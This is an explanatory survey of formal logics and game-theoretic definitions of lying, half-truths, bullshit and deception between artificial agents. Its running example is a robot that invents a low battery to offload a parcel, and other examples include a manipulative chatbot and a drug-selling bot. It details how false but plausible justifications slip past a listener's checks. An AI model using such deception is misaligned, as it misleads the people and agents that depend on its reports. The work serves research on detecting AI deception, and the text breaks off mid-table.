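# False justifications in persuasion between artificial agents

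## What is a persuasion dialogue, and what is a false but plausible justification?

An artificial agent is a computer program, or a robot controlled by one, that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal. Agents that share a warehouse, market or computer network often depend on one another, and an agent that needs help usually has to ask for it and give a reason. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have used logic and argumentation theory, the study of how people argue, to design such exchanges. Many of their designs assume that speakers are honest. A false justification is a reason that a speaker believes is false but gives anyway to get a listener to act.

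We need an account of what a machine believes before we can say that it asserts something it does not believe. An agent is usually described by its beliefs (what it takes to be true), its desires or goals (what it would like to be true) and its intentions (the goals it has settled on pursuing). Parsons and McBurney (2002), in *Argumentation-based dialogues for agent co-ordination*, give each agent a store of formulas in which every entry is a belief, a desire or an intention. The store is private, so other agents see only the messages and can never fully check them against the sender's beliefs.

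### Two robots and a battery

In an invented example, two robots, A and B, deliver parcels for the same team. A has a full battery and a parcel it would rather not carry. B intends to stick to its own round. A tells B, "My battery is nearly empty, so take my parcel."

Let ψ stand for "A's battery is nearly empty" and φ for "taking the parcel is best for the team". A believes neither. B believes that ψ implies φ (ψ → φ), because a robot that stops halfway strands its load. B knows nothing about the state of A's battery.

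A's justification is false but plausible. It is "false" because A believes it is false, and it would still count as false if A's gauge were broken and the battery really were running out. It is "plausible" because nothing B knows rules ψ out, even if B has no evidence for ψ. If B had watched A roll off the charger a minute earlier, the same justification would still be false but no longer plausible. A's message is a lie even if B doesn't believe ψ, but it is deception only if B comes to believe ψ. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) takes this usage of "deception" from philosophers.

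### Kinds of dialogue

Most research on persuasion between artificial agents starts from a classification of dialogues that the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe published in 1995. It sorts dialogues by their starting situation, the goal of the dialogue as a whole, and the participants' individual aims, which may conflict with that goal. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) reprints the scheme, which is roughly as follows.

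| Type | Starting situation | Goal of the dialogue | Aim of each participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Settle the conflict by talking | Persuade the other |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests, and a need to cooperate | A deal | Get the most for oneself |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | Agreed knowledge | Find a proof, or destroy one |
| Deliberation | Something needs doing | A decision | Influence the decision |
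| Information-seeking | One party lacks knowledge | Spread the knowledge | Gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge |
| Eristic (a quarrel) | Antagonism | A provisional accommodation | Hit the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers |

Hiding knowledge is the closest thing to dishonesty in the table. The dialogue types are idealised, and real conversations mix them. In an example from Parsons and McBurney, a negotiation over a car may include information-seeking about what the buyer wants and persuasion about what a particular model is worth.

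Persuasion can aim at a belief or at an action. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney drew up a grid for each in *Computational Representation of Persuasive Argument*. In the grid for beliefs, persuasion can arise when one party believes a statement and the other believes its negation. If one party has a view and the other has none, the dialogue is information-seeking. The grid for actions has the same structure but uses what each party wants done instead of what each believes.

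The robots occupy a different cell in each grid. They disagree about the parcel, so A has to persuade B. B has no view about the battery, and A is the obvious one to ask. This is presumably part of what makes a battery a good thing to lie about, because B receives the doubtful part of the message as information and has no position of its own to defend.

Theorists have disagreed about whether the scheme should include persuasion to act, since Walton seemed at first to limit persuasion to statements. *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* (2013), by Katie Atkinson, Trevor Bench-Capon and Douglas Walton, includes it and explains what changes when the subject is an action. A belief should fit the world, so both parties judge it against the same facts, whereas an action is supposed to make the world fit someone's desires, which in persuasion are the listener's.

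In one example, three people are choosing a restaurant. Harry cares only that the food is Thai. He persuades Jane, who wants a healthy meal, by pointing out that Thai food has lots of vegetables, and George, who is watching the cost, by showing that the meal and the cab together cost no more than dinner at the Italian place. Harry's reasons are true, but they are not why he wants Thai food. The rules of the dialogue allow this. A speaker must take any reason it gives from its own knowledge. The reason must also yield the conclusion when added to what the listener has already accepted in the conversation. A false justification meets the second requirement but breaks the first. Robot A has found a reason that works on B, but that reason is not in A's own knowledge.

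A appeals to what is best *for the team*, which also sounds like deliberation, where the parties build a shared standard and pool what they know. Persuasion and deliberation use the same kinds of utterance, and an observer may be unable to tell them apart. The participants may also disagree about which one they are in. B may well think it is deliberating with a colleague while A is only trying to get rid of a parcel.

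Negotiation is easier to separate from persuasion. Suppose A had said, "Take my parcel and I will carry two of yours tomorrow." B might find the offer poor, or doubt that A would keep to it, but could hardly call it untrue. Walton and Macagno distinguish the two by their commitments, the positions that a party publicly takes on in a dialogue. A commitment in persuasion is a claim that something is so, while in negotiation it is a concession of goods or services. False justifications enter negotiation when a party backs its offer with a reason ("I can't do better than two, my battery is nearly empty"), because the dialogue then becomes persuasion for as long as the reason is in dispute.

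### From hearing to acting

A gets what it wants only if B receives the reason, believes ψ, concludes φ, and then takes the parcel. Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. The message may get lost, or B may receive it and doubt it. B may believe that the battery is low but not conclude φ, for example because a third robot is closer. Or B may agree that taking the parcel would be best but not take it, because its own delivery is already late.

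Walton's *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation* gives a four-part definition of rational persuasion that corresponds fairly closely to the first three steps. A speaker rationally persuades a listener of a claim if the listener does not yet accept the claim, the speaker presents an argument for it, the listener accepts all the premises, and the argument is valid by the standards the two agreed at the outset. The listener is then rationally obliged to accept the claim unless it can argue back. None of the four conditions concerns what the speaker believes, so if B takes A's word about the battery, A has rationally persuaded B, and B has made no mistake in reasoning.

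Parsons and McBurney define an argument as a pair (H, h), where h is the conclusion and H is a set of formulas that is consistent, entails h, and contains nothing superfluous. B's argument is ({ψ, ψ → φ}, φ). B already had ψ → φ, so A only had to supply ψ.

Getting from φ to an action, such as a robot picking up a parcel, is harder, and formal models of dialogue often don't cover that step. *Demonstrating the Distinctions Between Persuasion and Deliberation Dialogues*, by Kirchev, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, implements the restaurant example in software. The program treats a persuasion dialogue as over once every participant has committed itself to the statement that the persuader's restaurant is acceptable, even if nobody goes there.

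Atkinson and colleagues explain why the last step does not follow automatically. Suppose a traveller has to be in London at 4.15, knows that the 2.30 train will get there in time, and concludes that the 2.30 is the train to catch. Someone could accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, because there may be another way to get there, catching the train may rule out something better, or its side effects may be bad enough to make the trip not worth it. Atkinson and colleagues therefore treat an argument for action as a presumption, which stands until somebody raises a good objection. A full argument specifies the current circumstances, the action to take, the new circumstances it will bring about, the goal these will achieve, and the value that achieving the goal will promote. They list sixteen critical questions that a listener can ask about such an argument.

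A's message gives only the circumstances (a low battery) and the action (take the parcel). B fills in the rest: the parcel will be on B's rack, it will arrive on time, and the team will run well. Atkinson and colleagues observe that people leave out the same elements in ordinary argument, hoping that the audience will supply goals and values it already likes. This helps a liar, because everything B supplies is sincere and may well be correct. B could ask about side effects, rival goals, or whether punctuality matters, and A could answer truthfully each time. B would address the lie directly by asking whether the circumstances are as A described them.

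### Arguments that attack one another

B may also have reasons against taking the parcel, and then needs a way to decide which arguments to accept. The standard tool is the argumentation framework, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It consists of a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which others. Dung left out the arguments' internal structure, so a framework can be drawn as a diagram with dots for arguments and arrows for attacks.

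Take three arguments:

- x: B should take A's parcel, because A needs help with it.
- y: A needs no help, because it can finish the delivery itself.
- z: A cannot finish the delivery itself, because its battery is nearly empty.

Here y attacks x, and z attacks y. A labelling marks each argument as *in* (accepted), *out* (rejected) or *undecided*. An argument is *in* if it has no attackers or all its attackers are *out*, *out* if at least one attacker is *in*, and *undecided* otherwise. Some frameworks have several labellings that follow these rules. The grounded labelling is the one with the fewest accepted arguments. To find it, we label all unattacked arguments *in* and the arguments they attack *out*. We then label *in* any argument whose attackers are now all *out*, label the arguments it attacks *out*, and repeat until nothing changes. The remaining arguments are *undecided*.

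| Situation | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before A mentions its battery | out | in | (absent) |
| After A mentions its battery | in | out | in |
| As before, but y also attacks z | undecided | undecided | undecided |

In the first row, nothing attacks y, so y is in and x, the case for helping, is out. In the second row, A's message adds z, which attacks y. Nothing attacks z, so z is in, y is out, and x is back in. In the third row, B saw A leave the charger and can use that to attack z. Now y and z attack each other, so the procedure has no unattacked argument to start from, and the grounded labelling, which is cautious, leaves x, y and z undecided.

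The middle row is the one that matters for A. The argument z is in only because B has no counterargument. A true report of a low battery would produce the same diagram with the same labels, because the framework cannot represent A's belief that z's premise is false.

### Why the early systems assumed sincere speakers

Dialogue systems add rules about who may say what, and many early systems used those rules to exclude lying. In *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues*, an agent may claim a statement only if it can derive that statement from its knowledge together with its existing commitments. The paper acknowledges that an agent may lie, which it calls "a misuse of the speech act", and mentions that an agent might do so for advantage, but does not discuss it further.

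Some persuasion dialogue systems do not require sincerity. In *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, a review of the field, Prakken (2006) deliberately assumed no link between an agent's public commitments and its private beliefs. His example is a defendant who maintains his innocence in court while knowing that he is guilty. Such systems let robot A assert ψ, but they do not represent the assertion as a lie, because their rules do not refer to A's beliefs. Prakken also distinguishes the rules of the game from the skill of playing it well, which makes lying part of a player's strategy.

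Some systems did tie what an agent says to what it believes. Researchers in Toulouse and Liverpool, including Parsons and McBurney, required an agent to have an argument for whatever it asserts. The loosest version of this rule accepts any argument, while stricter versions require one that survives the agent's own counterarguments. Robot A has no argument for ψ, so even the loosest version blocks its message. Prakken notes that strong assumptions like these made it possible to prove properties of the dialogues.

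Parsons and McBurney, for instance, prove that if two agents discussing a plan under the strictest rules reach agreement, then a plan that both find acceptable can be constructed from their combined knowledge. This sort of guarantee no longer holds if even one lie is allowed. A and B's combined knowledge includes ¬ψ (the battery is *not* nearly empty) and ψ → φ, and φ does not follow from those, yet B ends up accepting φ.

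A rule about an agent's beliefs is hard to enforce because nobody outside the agent can see whether it obeys. Parsons and McBurney acknowledge that agents may lie, and that a sufficiently sophisticated one will always be able to pass for truthful. They therefore let the listener challenge any statement and check the reasons against its own knowledge, so that it accepts only what it has no reason to doubt. This would catch a careless liar, but B has no reason to doubt ψ. A false but plausible justification by definition passes a check against what the listener already knows.

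## How does a model represent a speaker who knows the justification is false?

A dialogue system that forbids lying cannot represent a speaker who lies. Sklar, Parsons and Davies (2004) therefore loosened the rules of one such system in *When is it okay to lie?* so that an agent may contradict its own beliefs. They had practical uses in mind, such as a simulated teacher that might give a wrong answer so that the pupil has to explain the right one, or a car-buying program that might understate what its owner is willing to pay.

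### Changing the rule for "assert"

The older system, which Parsons helped build, required an agent A to have an argument for any statement p that it asserted to another agent B. The argument could draw on A's private beliefs (Σ) and B's public commitments (CS), and it had to be acceptable, meaning that either nothing undercut it or every argument that undercut it was itself undercut. Sklar and colleagues kept this rule for honest assertions and added another for lies, which uses an extra set, J, of statements that A does not believe but is ready to offer as if it did.

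| Rule | What A needs before it may assert p |
|---|---|
| Original | An acceptable argument for p from Σ ∪ CS |
| Added | An acceptable argument for ¬p from Σ ∪ CS, and an acceptable argument for p from Σ ∪ CS ∪ J |

The message has the same effect under both rules: p joins A's commitments, and B's stay as they were.

A knows its battery is full, so the original rule forbids it to assert ψ ("A's battery is nearly empty"). The added rule allows the assertion if J contains something that supports ψ. J might contain only ψ itself, which makes the claim a barefaced lie. It could instead contain "I have been out since dawn without charging", which A can offer if B asks how it knows.

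Under the added rule, B receives assert(ψ), exactly as it would from an honest robot. A separate message type, lie(p), would reveal A's lie, because the listener receives a message's type along with its content.

If B challenges ψ, A may have to assert more of J, and any of these falsehoods may contradict something true that A wants to say later. Sklar and colleagues give A a separate J for each listener so that it can track what it has told each one. When A retracts a lie, it removes it from the set. They also argue that false reasons are generally no harder to compute than an acceptable argument for something true, and may be easier in the short term.

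The added rule does not depend on what A wants B to believe, so the teacher's wrong answer counts as a lie even though the teacher hopes the pupil will reject it. The model also cannot represent a robot that claims its battery is low without ever having checked it. That robot has no argument for either ψ or ¬ψ, so neither rule allows it to make the claim.

### A logic of belief, intention and communication

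Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, handle both cases with a logic that has three operators:

- Bel(A, ψ): A believes ψ.
- Int(A, ψ): A intends that ψ.
- Com(A, B, ψ): A communicates ψ to B.

(The paper shortens these to B, I and C, and calls the logic BIC.) The operators can be nested, so Int(A, Bel(B, ψ)) means that A intends B to believe ψ.

Bel(A, ψ) is true if ψ holds in every possible situation that fits A's beliefs, and the other two operators work similarly. The axioms make an agent's beliefs consistent. They also make an agent believe everything that follows logically from its beliefs, which Sakama and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Finally, an agent is aware of what it believes, intends and communicates, so a liar always believes that it is lying.

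Communication is sincere if the speaker believes what it communicates:

Com(A, B, ψ) ∧ Bel(A, ψ)

For a lie, the speaker must believe the opposite and intend the listener to believe the statement:

Com(A, B, ψ) ∧ Bel(A, ¬ψ) ∧ Int(A, Bel(B, ψ))

Because of the condition on intention, the teacher does not count as lying. Heidenreich compared several formal definitions of lying with the conditions that most philosophers accept and found that this one, from a 2010 paper by the same group, was the first to meet them all.

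Sometimes a speaker can't expect the listener to believe the statement itself. Sakama and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher James Mahon, in which a crime boss discovers that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent and tells him there are no informants in the organisation. The agent knows this is false, but he may conclude that the boss believes it. This is a lie about truthfulness rather than an ordinary lie about truth. Its formula ends in Int(A, Bel(B, Bel(A, ψ))). Robot A might try such a lie if it knew that B had seen it roll off the charger. B would not believe ψ, but might believe that A had a faulty gauge and was reporting the reading in good faith.

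### Lies with objectives, and other forms of dishonesty

A doesn't care what B thinks about batteries except as a way of getting rid of the parcel. Sakama and colleagues define a lie with an objective to cover this. As before, φ stands for "taking the parcel is best for the team". A lies about ψ with the objective φ if five conditions hold:

1. Int(A, Bel(B, φ)): A intends B to believe φ.
2. ¬Bel(A, Bel(B, φ)): A does not believe that B already believes φ.
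3. Bel(A, Bel(B, ψ → φ)): A believes that B accepts the step from ψ to φ.
4. Bel(A, ¬ψ): A believes that its battery is not nearly empty.
5. Com(A, B, ψ): A tells B that it is.

This definition comes closest in the paper to describing a false justification, because it separates the reason from what the reason is for. Condition 3 also requires A to have a view of how B reasons, which an ordinary lie does not require.

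The definition does not require A to intend that B believe ψ. Suppose a woman falsely tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove. She may not care whether he believes her, as long as he concludes that she can't talk. The definition also doesn't require the objective to be false. If A thought that B should take the parcel, and cited the battery only because the real reason would take longer to explain, all five conditions could still hold.

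The objective is always to make the listener believe something. In the paper's example, a salesperson lies about a product's quality so that the customer will buy it, and the formula represents this as the customer believing "buy". The logic does not represent the purchase itself or B's picking up the parcel. Representing those actions would require a logic that links belief to choice.

The other forms of dishonesty require changing what A believes or says. Sakama and colleagues take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and use it for a statement that the speaker believes to be neither true nor false. A would be bullshitting if it had never read its gauge. Withholding means keeping quiet about something one believes, with the intention that the other not believe it. A half-truth is a sincere statement that the speaker expects to lead the listener to a false conclusion.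 In the paper's example, John wants to marry Mary and truthfully tells her that he has a permanent job, but doesn't tell her that the company is nearly bankrupt. A could tell a half-truth with ω, "my low-battery warning came on this morning", if the warning did come on but A has charged since.

| Form | What A communicates | What A believes | What A intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere communication | ψ | ψ | Nothing required |
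| Lie about truth | ψ | ¬ψ | B believes ψ |
| Lie about truthfulness | ψ | ¬ψ | B believes that A believes ψ |
| Lie with an objective | ψ | ¬ψ; B accepts ψ → φ | B believes φ |
| Bullshit | ψ | Neither ψ nor ¬ψ | Nothing required |
| Withholding | Not ¬ψ | ¬ψ | B does not believe ¬ψ |
| Half-truth | ω, and not ¬ψ | ω and ¬ψ; B accepts ω → ψ | B believes ω and ψ |

For a lie with an objective or a half-truth, A must also not believe that B has already reached the conclusion.

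In the story as told, A's message is both a lie about truth and a lie with an objective. It is also withholding, since Sakama and colleagues prove that anyone who lies about ψ withholds ¬ψ. They also prove that a lie combined with a sincere statement is still a lie, so A's message would still be a lie if A truthfully added that the parcel is due at noon. Any message that a speaker intends the listener to believe must be sincere, a lie or bullshit.

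### Lies that turn out true, and listeners who are not fooled

If A claims that its battery is nearly empty (ψ) while its gauge wrongly reads full, A has still lied even though ψ is true, because the definition requires A to believe that ψ is false, Bel(A, ¬ψ), but does not require ψ to be false.

Under some definitions, the robot with the broken gauge has not lied. Caminada (2009), in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, defines lying as saying p while *knowing* that p is false, and in standard logic nobody can know something untrue. Heidenreich objects to this definition because it mentions neither a listener nor an intention to deceive.

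B's actual beliefs don't appear in the definition of a lie either, which mentions B's beliefs only as part of what A intends. Sakama and colleagues deliberately left out B's change of belief, because A does the same thing whether or not B believes the message. Their logic would also have trouble expressing the change, because it describes a single moment, in which A sends the message and B hears it, and a change of belief involves at least two moments. They suggest that a temporal or dynamic logic would suit this better.

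They do sketch how to define deception, which requires the lie to succeed. They add a connective ⇒, where p ⇒ q means that q is a consequence of p, and A then deceives B by lying if

(A lies to B about ψ) ⇒ Bel(B, ψ).

Even this does not account for B's earlier beliefs. A lie also counts as deception if B already believed that A's battery was low and would have changed its mind without the lie.

### Classes and degrees of dishonesty

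Caminada divides dishonesty into lies, bullshit and deception. He uses "deception" to mean giving someone correct information from which they will probably draw a wrong conclusion, which Sakama and colleagues later called a half-truth. He is more interested than they are in why an agent would choose one class over another. A financial adviser who earns commission wants clients to believe particular things about particular products, and so has a reason to lie or, more likely, to deceive. An adviser who charges by the hour doesn't mind what clients believe as long as the advice sounds expert, and so is tempted to bullshit. Robot A is like the adviser on commission because it needs B to believe one specific thing, and a different claim, such as that its battery was full, would not serve its purpose.

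Caminada also explains why half-truths work. If we tell someone that Tweety is a bird but not that Tweety is a penguin, they will conclude that Tweety can fly. An omission produces a wrong conclusion only if the listener reasons by rules with exceptions. In classical logic, extra information never cancels a conclusion, so a listener who is missing a fact can only draw too few conclusions.

The BIC treatment of half-truths is flawed because two half-truths with the same false conclusion always combine into one. Sakama and colleagues write that this doesn't always happen, since a listener who hears both might no longer draw the conclusion. That seems right about listeners, but under their axioms, if B believes ω → ψ, it must also believe (ω and anything else) → ψ. For the same reason, B must give up ω → ψ before it can reason that A's battery is fine because A has charged since the warning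 came on this morning.

Sakama and colleagues also rank the forms of dishonesty. An agent should prefer a half-truth to withholding, withholding to bullshit, and bullshit to a lie, and if it has to lie, it should tell the smallest lie that works. They offer these as maxims that agents should ideally follow, partly on moral grounds and partly because a bigger lie is easier to detect. If B knew that A followed the ranking and caught A lying, B could expect A to use all the other forms too. B could infer less from catching A in a half-truth, because A might still refuse to lie.

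These definitions all treat belief as yes or no, but a speaker may change a listener's mind gradually. In *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025) give every argument a strength between 0 and 1. Supporting arguments raise it, attacking arguments lower it, and the listener moves from disbelief to belief when it passes a threshold. A speaker is truthful if it believes its argument, lies if it disbelieves it, and bluffs if it does neither. A dialogue counts as successful manipulation only if the listener's belief changes, the speaker intends the change, and the speaker conceals where the argument is heading. The speaker conceals the direction if the listener accepts each step from the argument to the target claim but sees no direct link between the two.

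Their example comes from a real case, in which a chatbot encouraged a man who later tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. The threshold is 0.3. The man says he thinks his purpose is to kill the Queen, and this claim starts at a strength of 0.2. The chatbot says that this is very wise, and the strength rises to 0.8. He asks why, which the model treats as an attack on the chatbot's reply, and the strength falls to 0.4. The chatbot answers that he is very well trained, which counters the attack, and the strength returns to 0.8. Robot A could influence B in a similar way, by mentioning in the morning that cold weather is hard on its battery and at noon that the charger was slow.

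In this model, arguments have degrees, but whether a speaker is lying still depends on a yes-or-no belief. Brännström and colleagues classify "very wise" as a lie and "very well trained" as a bluff because of the beliefs they assigned to the chatbot. They also classify the man's opening statement as a lie, because they assume he doesn't believe it at first. The exchange itself doesn't show that the chatbot disbelieved its reply, or that it had any beliefs.

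### Does a learned system have beliefs to contradict?

The designers of the early systems wrote their agents' beliefs as formulas, so anyone with access to the program could look up whether A believed ¬ψ. A neural network learns by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can simply look up ¬ψ among them. If such a system has no beliefs, it can't contradict them, and none of the definitions of lying above applies to it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a milder version of the problem for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Their beliefs change easily with context, and they readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A language model that says its battery is low may just be playing a robot with a low battery.

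One response is to define deception without mentioning beliefs, as Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) did in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*. Roughly, A has an incentive to deceive B about the battery if A's best strategy influences what B does, would have no influence if B could read the gauge for itself, and B would act differently if it could. This definition is broad. In one of their examples, an AI is rewarded for accurate predictions about a diamond in a vault, and makes them in coordinates too precise for a human to understand, so the human can't tell whether the diamond is still there. The AI counts as having an incentive to deceive, although it gains nothing from the human's confusion. In another example, an AI has an incentive to deceive a human commander by blocking an intelligence report that it hasn't read itself. They considered the broad definition useful for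 safety guarantees but too coarse for describing what an agent is doing.

A year later Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, brought belief and intention back, but defined both by behaviour. A structural causal game is a diagram of a game in which arrows show what causes what and what each player can observe. This lets one ask how a player would have acted if something had been different. The definitions are as follows:

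- An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knows the statement is true, and would have acted differently had it known the statement was false.
- An agent intends to influence something if that was the reason for its decision, so that it would have decided otherwise had the effect already been achieved.
- S deceives T about a statement if S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes the statement and it is false, and S does not believe it.

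The main example is a war game in which a weak army defends its position, as a strong one would, to avoid an attack. The same game fits the robots if the parts are renamed. When A asks for help, its battery is low nine times out of ten. A gets 2 points if B takes the parcel and 1 point for an accurate report. B gets 1 point for taking the parcel when the battery is low or leaving it when the battery is full. In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither robot can improve on alone), A always says "low" and B takes the parcel whenever A says so. When its battery is full, A gets 2 points for lying and 1 for honesty.

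On a day when A's battery is full, B takes the parcel, as it would if it knew the battery was low. It would have left the parcel if it had known the battery was full. So B believes ψ, and ψ is false. A intends B to take the parcel, because if B were going to take it anyway, A would have reported honestly and collected the extra point. A does not believe ψ, because it says "low" whatever the state of its battery. A has therefore deceived B, and we can establish this without looking inside either robot.

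The definition also correctly excludes some accidents. If a submarine honestly signals the position of a minefield and noise garbles the message, it doesn't intend the other submarine to form a false belief. A tennis umpire who mistakenly calls a ball in is excluded too, because the umpire believes the call.

But the definition doesn't work well for a speaker who *knows* that the justification is false. A says "low" whatever its battery level, so by the behavioural test it believes neither that its battery is low nor that it is full. A would get the same result if it had no gauge. The test therefore cannot distinguish a lie from bullshit, at least in a game where A makes only one decision. If A also had to decide how far to drive from the charger, that choice would depend on the gauge and would reveal what A believes.

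Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions, and that yes-or-no belief is a crude measure. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) later made the first limit more precise. It gives two definitions of intention, one based on an agent's own view of the world and the other on its behaviour. It shows that the two agree if the agent would still choose the best action however its surroundings changed, a standard called robust optimality that few real robots meet.

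In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable. They prove that training which rewards only behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if every reward during training is correct. For example, one robot might report what it believes about its battery, while another reports whatever the warehouse's inspector would conclude. As long as the inspector is always right, the two behave identically and earn the same rewards. They differ only when the inspector makes a mistake, and the second robot then says something it believes is false. Training that does not favour one capable robot over another may produce either.

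A single decision, or a record of good behaviour, may not reveal what an agent believes, but more decisions help. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine language models sixteen questions about each of 500 cases. The cases covered three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and how a social science experiment turned out. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. If a model has something like a belief about a case, one number (its degree of belief) should account for all sixteen answers. Smolin and Wilder inferred that number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

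For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Asking one of the best models for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of using all its other answers. The weakest models did much worse, and they often changed their decisions when the same choice was worded as a bet. The objection that learned systems have no beliefs is a good deal weaker for recent models than for older or smaller ones, at least if a belief is whatever makes behaviour predictable in this way, though a sceptic could accept all the results and reject that definition.

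The models in these tests had no particular reason to hide their beliefs. Even in the Werewolf cases, they saw the game from the perspective of a player who was not the werewolf. To catch a lie, a researcher would have to measure a model's belief under conditions like these and then check whether the model contradicts that belief once it has something to gain.

The timing of the measurement matters too. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about the same case several times before giving a probability. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model followed. If robot A ran on a language model, asking a fresh copy of the model about the battery would not settle whether robot A had lied, because the copy might have reasoned its way to a different belief.

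## Why does a false belief lead the listener to act?

Sakama and colleagues' logic stops once B believes that it should take the parcel. *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) presents a logic that also covers the action. In it, an agent considers what could happen under each of its options, given its beliefs, and chooses by a fixed rule. A false belief leads the listener to act by changing how the options compare.

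### Persuading, deceiving and influencing

The logic works with possible futures, each a complete sequence of everyone's actions. An agent takes seriously only some of the futures it cannot rule out. It *knows* whatever holds in all the futures it cannot rule out, and *believes* whatever holds in all the ones it takes seriously. B can therefore believe something false but cannot know it.

Adapted to the notation used so far, the definitions need three more operators:

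- Know(A, p): A knows p, given the action it has chosen.
- Brings(A, p): A's action guarantees p whatever the other agents do, and p was not bound to happen anyway.
- Next(p): p holds one step later.

A persuades B of ψ ("A's battery is nearly empty") if A knows that its own action will make B believe ψ:

Persuades(A, B, ψ) = Know(A, Brings(A, Next(Bel(B, ψ))))

This includes keeping alive a belief that B would otherwise have dropped. Deception is persuasion by a speaker who believes the opposite:

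Deceives(A, B, ψ) = Persuades(A, B, ψ) ∧ Bel(A, Next(¬ψ))

Since ψ need not be false, A deceives B even if A's gauge is broken and its battery really is low.

Influence concerns what B does. A influences B to perform an action *a*, such as taking the parcel, if A knows that its own action creates a situation in which B will do *a* if B is rational:

Influences(A, B, a) = Know(A, Brings(A, Next(Rational(B) → Does(B, a))))

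### Optimists and pessimists

Bonnet and colleagues give each agent one thing it likes and one thing it dislikes. A future is good for the agent if it gets the first and avoids the second, bad if it misses the first and suffers the second, and neutral otherwise. There are two versions of "rational":

- An optimistic agent chooses an action whose *best* possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any other action.
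- A pessimistic agent chooses an action whose *worst* possible result is at least as good as the worst possible result of any other action.

"Possible" here means possible in the futures the agent takes seriously. Neither rule considers how likely a result is.

Suppose B wants A's parcel to arrive today, perhaps only because A wants it to (goal adoption), but doesn't want to finish its own round late. If B leaves the parcel, it will finish its round on time, and the parcel will arrive unless A breaks down. If B takes the parcel, everything may arrive on time, but B may run late, and in the worst case the parcel still won't arrive.

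| What A has said | If B leaves the parcel | If B takes the parcel | Optimistic B | Pessimistic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Good or neutral | Good, neutral or bad | Either | Leaves it |
| "My battery is nearly empty" | Neutral | Good, neutral or bad | Takes it | Leaves it |
| The same, with two further claims | Neutral or bad | Good or neutral | Takes it | Takes it |

Before A speaks, B thinks that either taking the parcel or leaving it might turn out well. Because B is optimistic, it has no reason to give up its plan to leave the parcel. Once B believes ψ, it no longer thinks leaving the parcel could turn out well, so it takes the parcel, even though it thinks no better of taking it than before.

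Proposition 3 in the paper is the general version of this. A influences B to do *a* under two conditions:

1. A persuades B that *a* may turn out well and that no other action will.
2. A knows that B will choose optimistically and will be able to do *a*.

After A's message, the best result of *a* is good and the best result of any other action is at most neutral, so the optimistic rule allows only *a*. A knows all this, so it knows that its message leads B to do *a*.

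Strictly speaking, the proposition must also require that B would not have done *a* anyway, since otherwise A has not influenced B. Suppose B already believed that leaving the parcel was sure to be bad and that taking it would be neutral. B would have taken it without being asked. A's lie might persuade B that taking the parcel could turn out well, but it would not change what B did.

A pessimistic B is harder to persuade. It believes the battery story and still leaves the parcel, because the worst result of leaving is neutral and the worst result of taking is bad. Bonnet and colleagues say that in the pessimistic counterpart of Proposition 3, A must persuade B that the action has no bad consequence and that every other action has one. So A has to change B's view of both taking and leaving the parcel. A might say that the customer will be in until midnight, so the parcel will arrive even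 if B runs late, and that if A stops in the aisle it could block B's route. These are the two further claims in the last row of the table. A could also use one stronger claim, that taking the parcel is certain to go perfectly. Either way, A has to claim more than it would to an optimist, and B may know something that contradicts it.

### The bot, John and Ann

In the paper's example, John has back pain and is looking at medical websites. A bot offers him a drug at a fair price and promises that it will remove all his pain and that he can take it for as long as he likes without becoming dependent. The bot knows that the drug is addictive. John buys it and starts taking it. His wife, Ann, finds out that the pills are dangerous and removes them from the closet, so John stops.

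In the formal version, John can take the drug or do nothing, and a future is good for him only if he is neither in pain nor addicted. The bot knows that after its message John will believe both that he will be free of pain if and only if he takes the drug and that the drug won't make him an addict. Given these beliefs, taking the drug is the only option that can turn out well, so an optimistic John takes it, and the bot has influenced him by persuasion.

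John would take the drug even if he were a pessimist, although Bonnet and colleagues assume that he is an optimist. The bot has promised a perfect result, so even the worst future that John takes seriously is a good one if he takes the drug. His optimism would matter if the bot had only said that the drug might help.

The proof also assumes that John believes from the start that *if* the bot recommends the drug, then the drug works and is safe. He learns from the message only that the bot recommends it, and he concludes that it works and is safe. Robot B would similarly have to believe in advance that if A reports a low battery, the battery is low. The logic explains how B gets from a belief to an action, but it assumes that B trusts A.

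Ann also influences John, but without persuading him of anything. With the pills gone, doing nothing is his only available action, so both rules select it. Bonnet and colleagues call this regimentation. Robot A could do the same by dropping the parcel onto B's rack and driving off.

### Malevolent, benevolent and reckless deception

Bonnet and colleagues distinguish three kinds of deception by what the deceiver thinks the false belief will do to the listener.

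| Kind | What A thinks, besides deceiving B about ψ | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Malevolent | A believes that if B believes ψ, the result will be bad for B | A charlatan selling a miracle cure for baldness |
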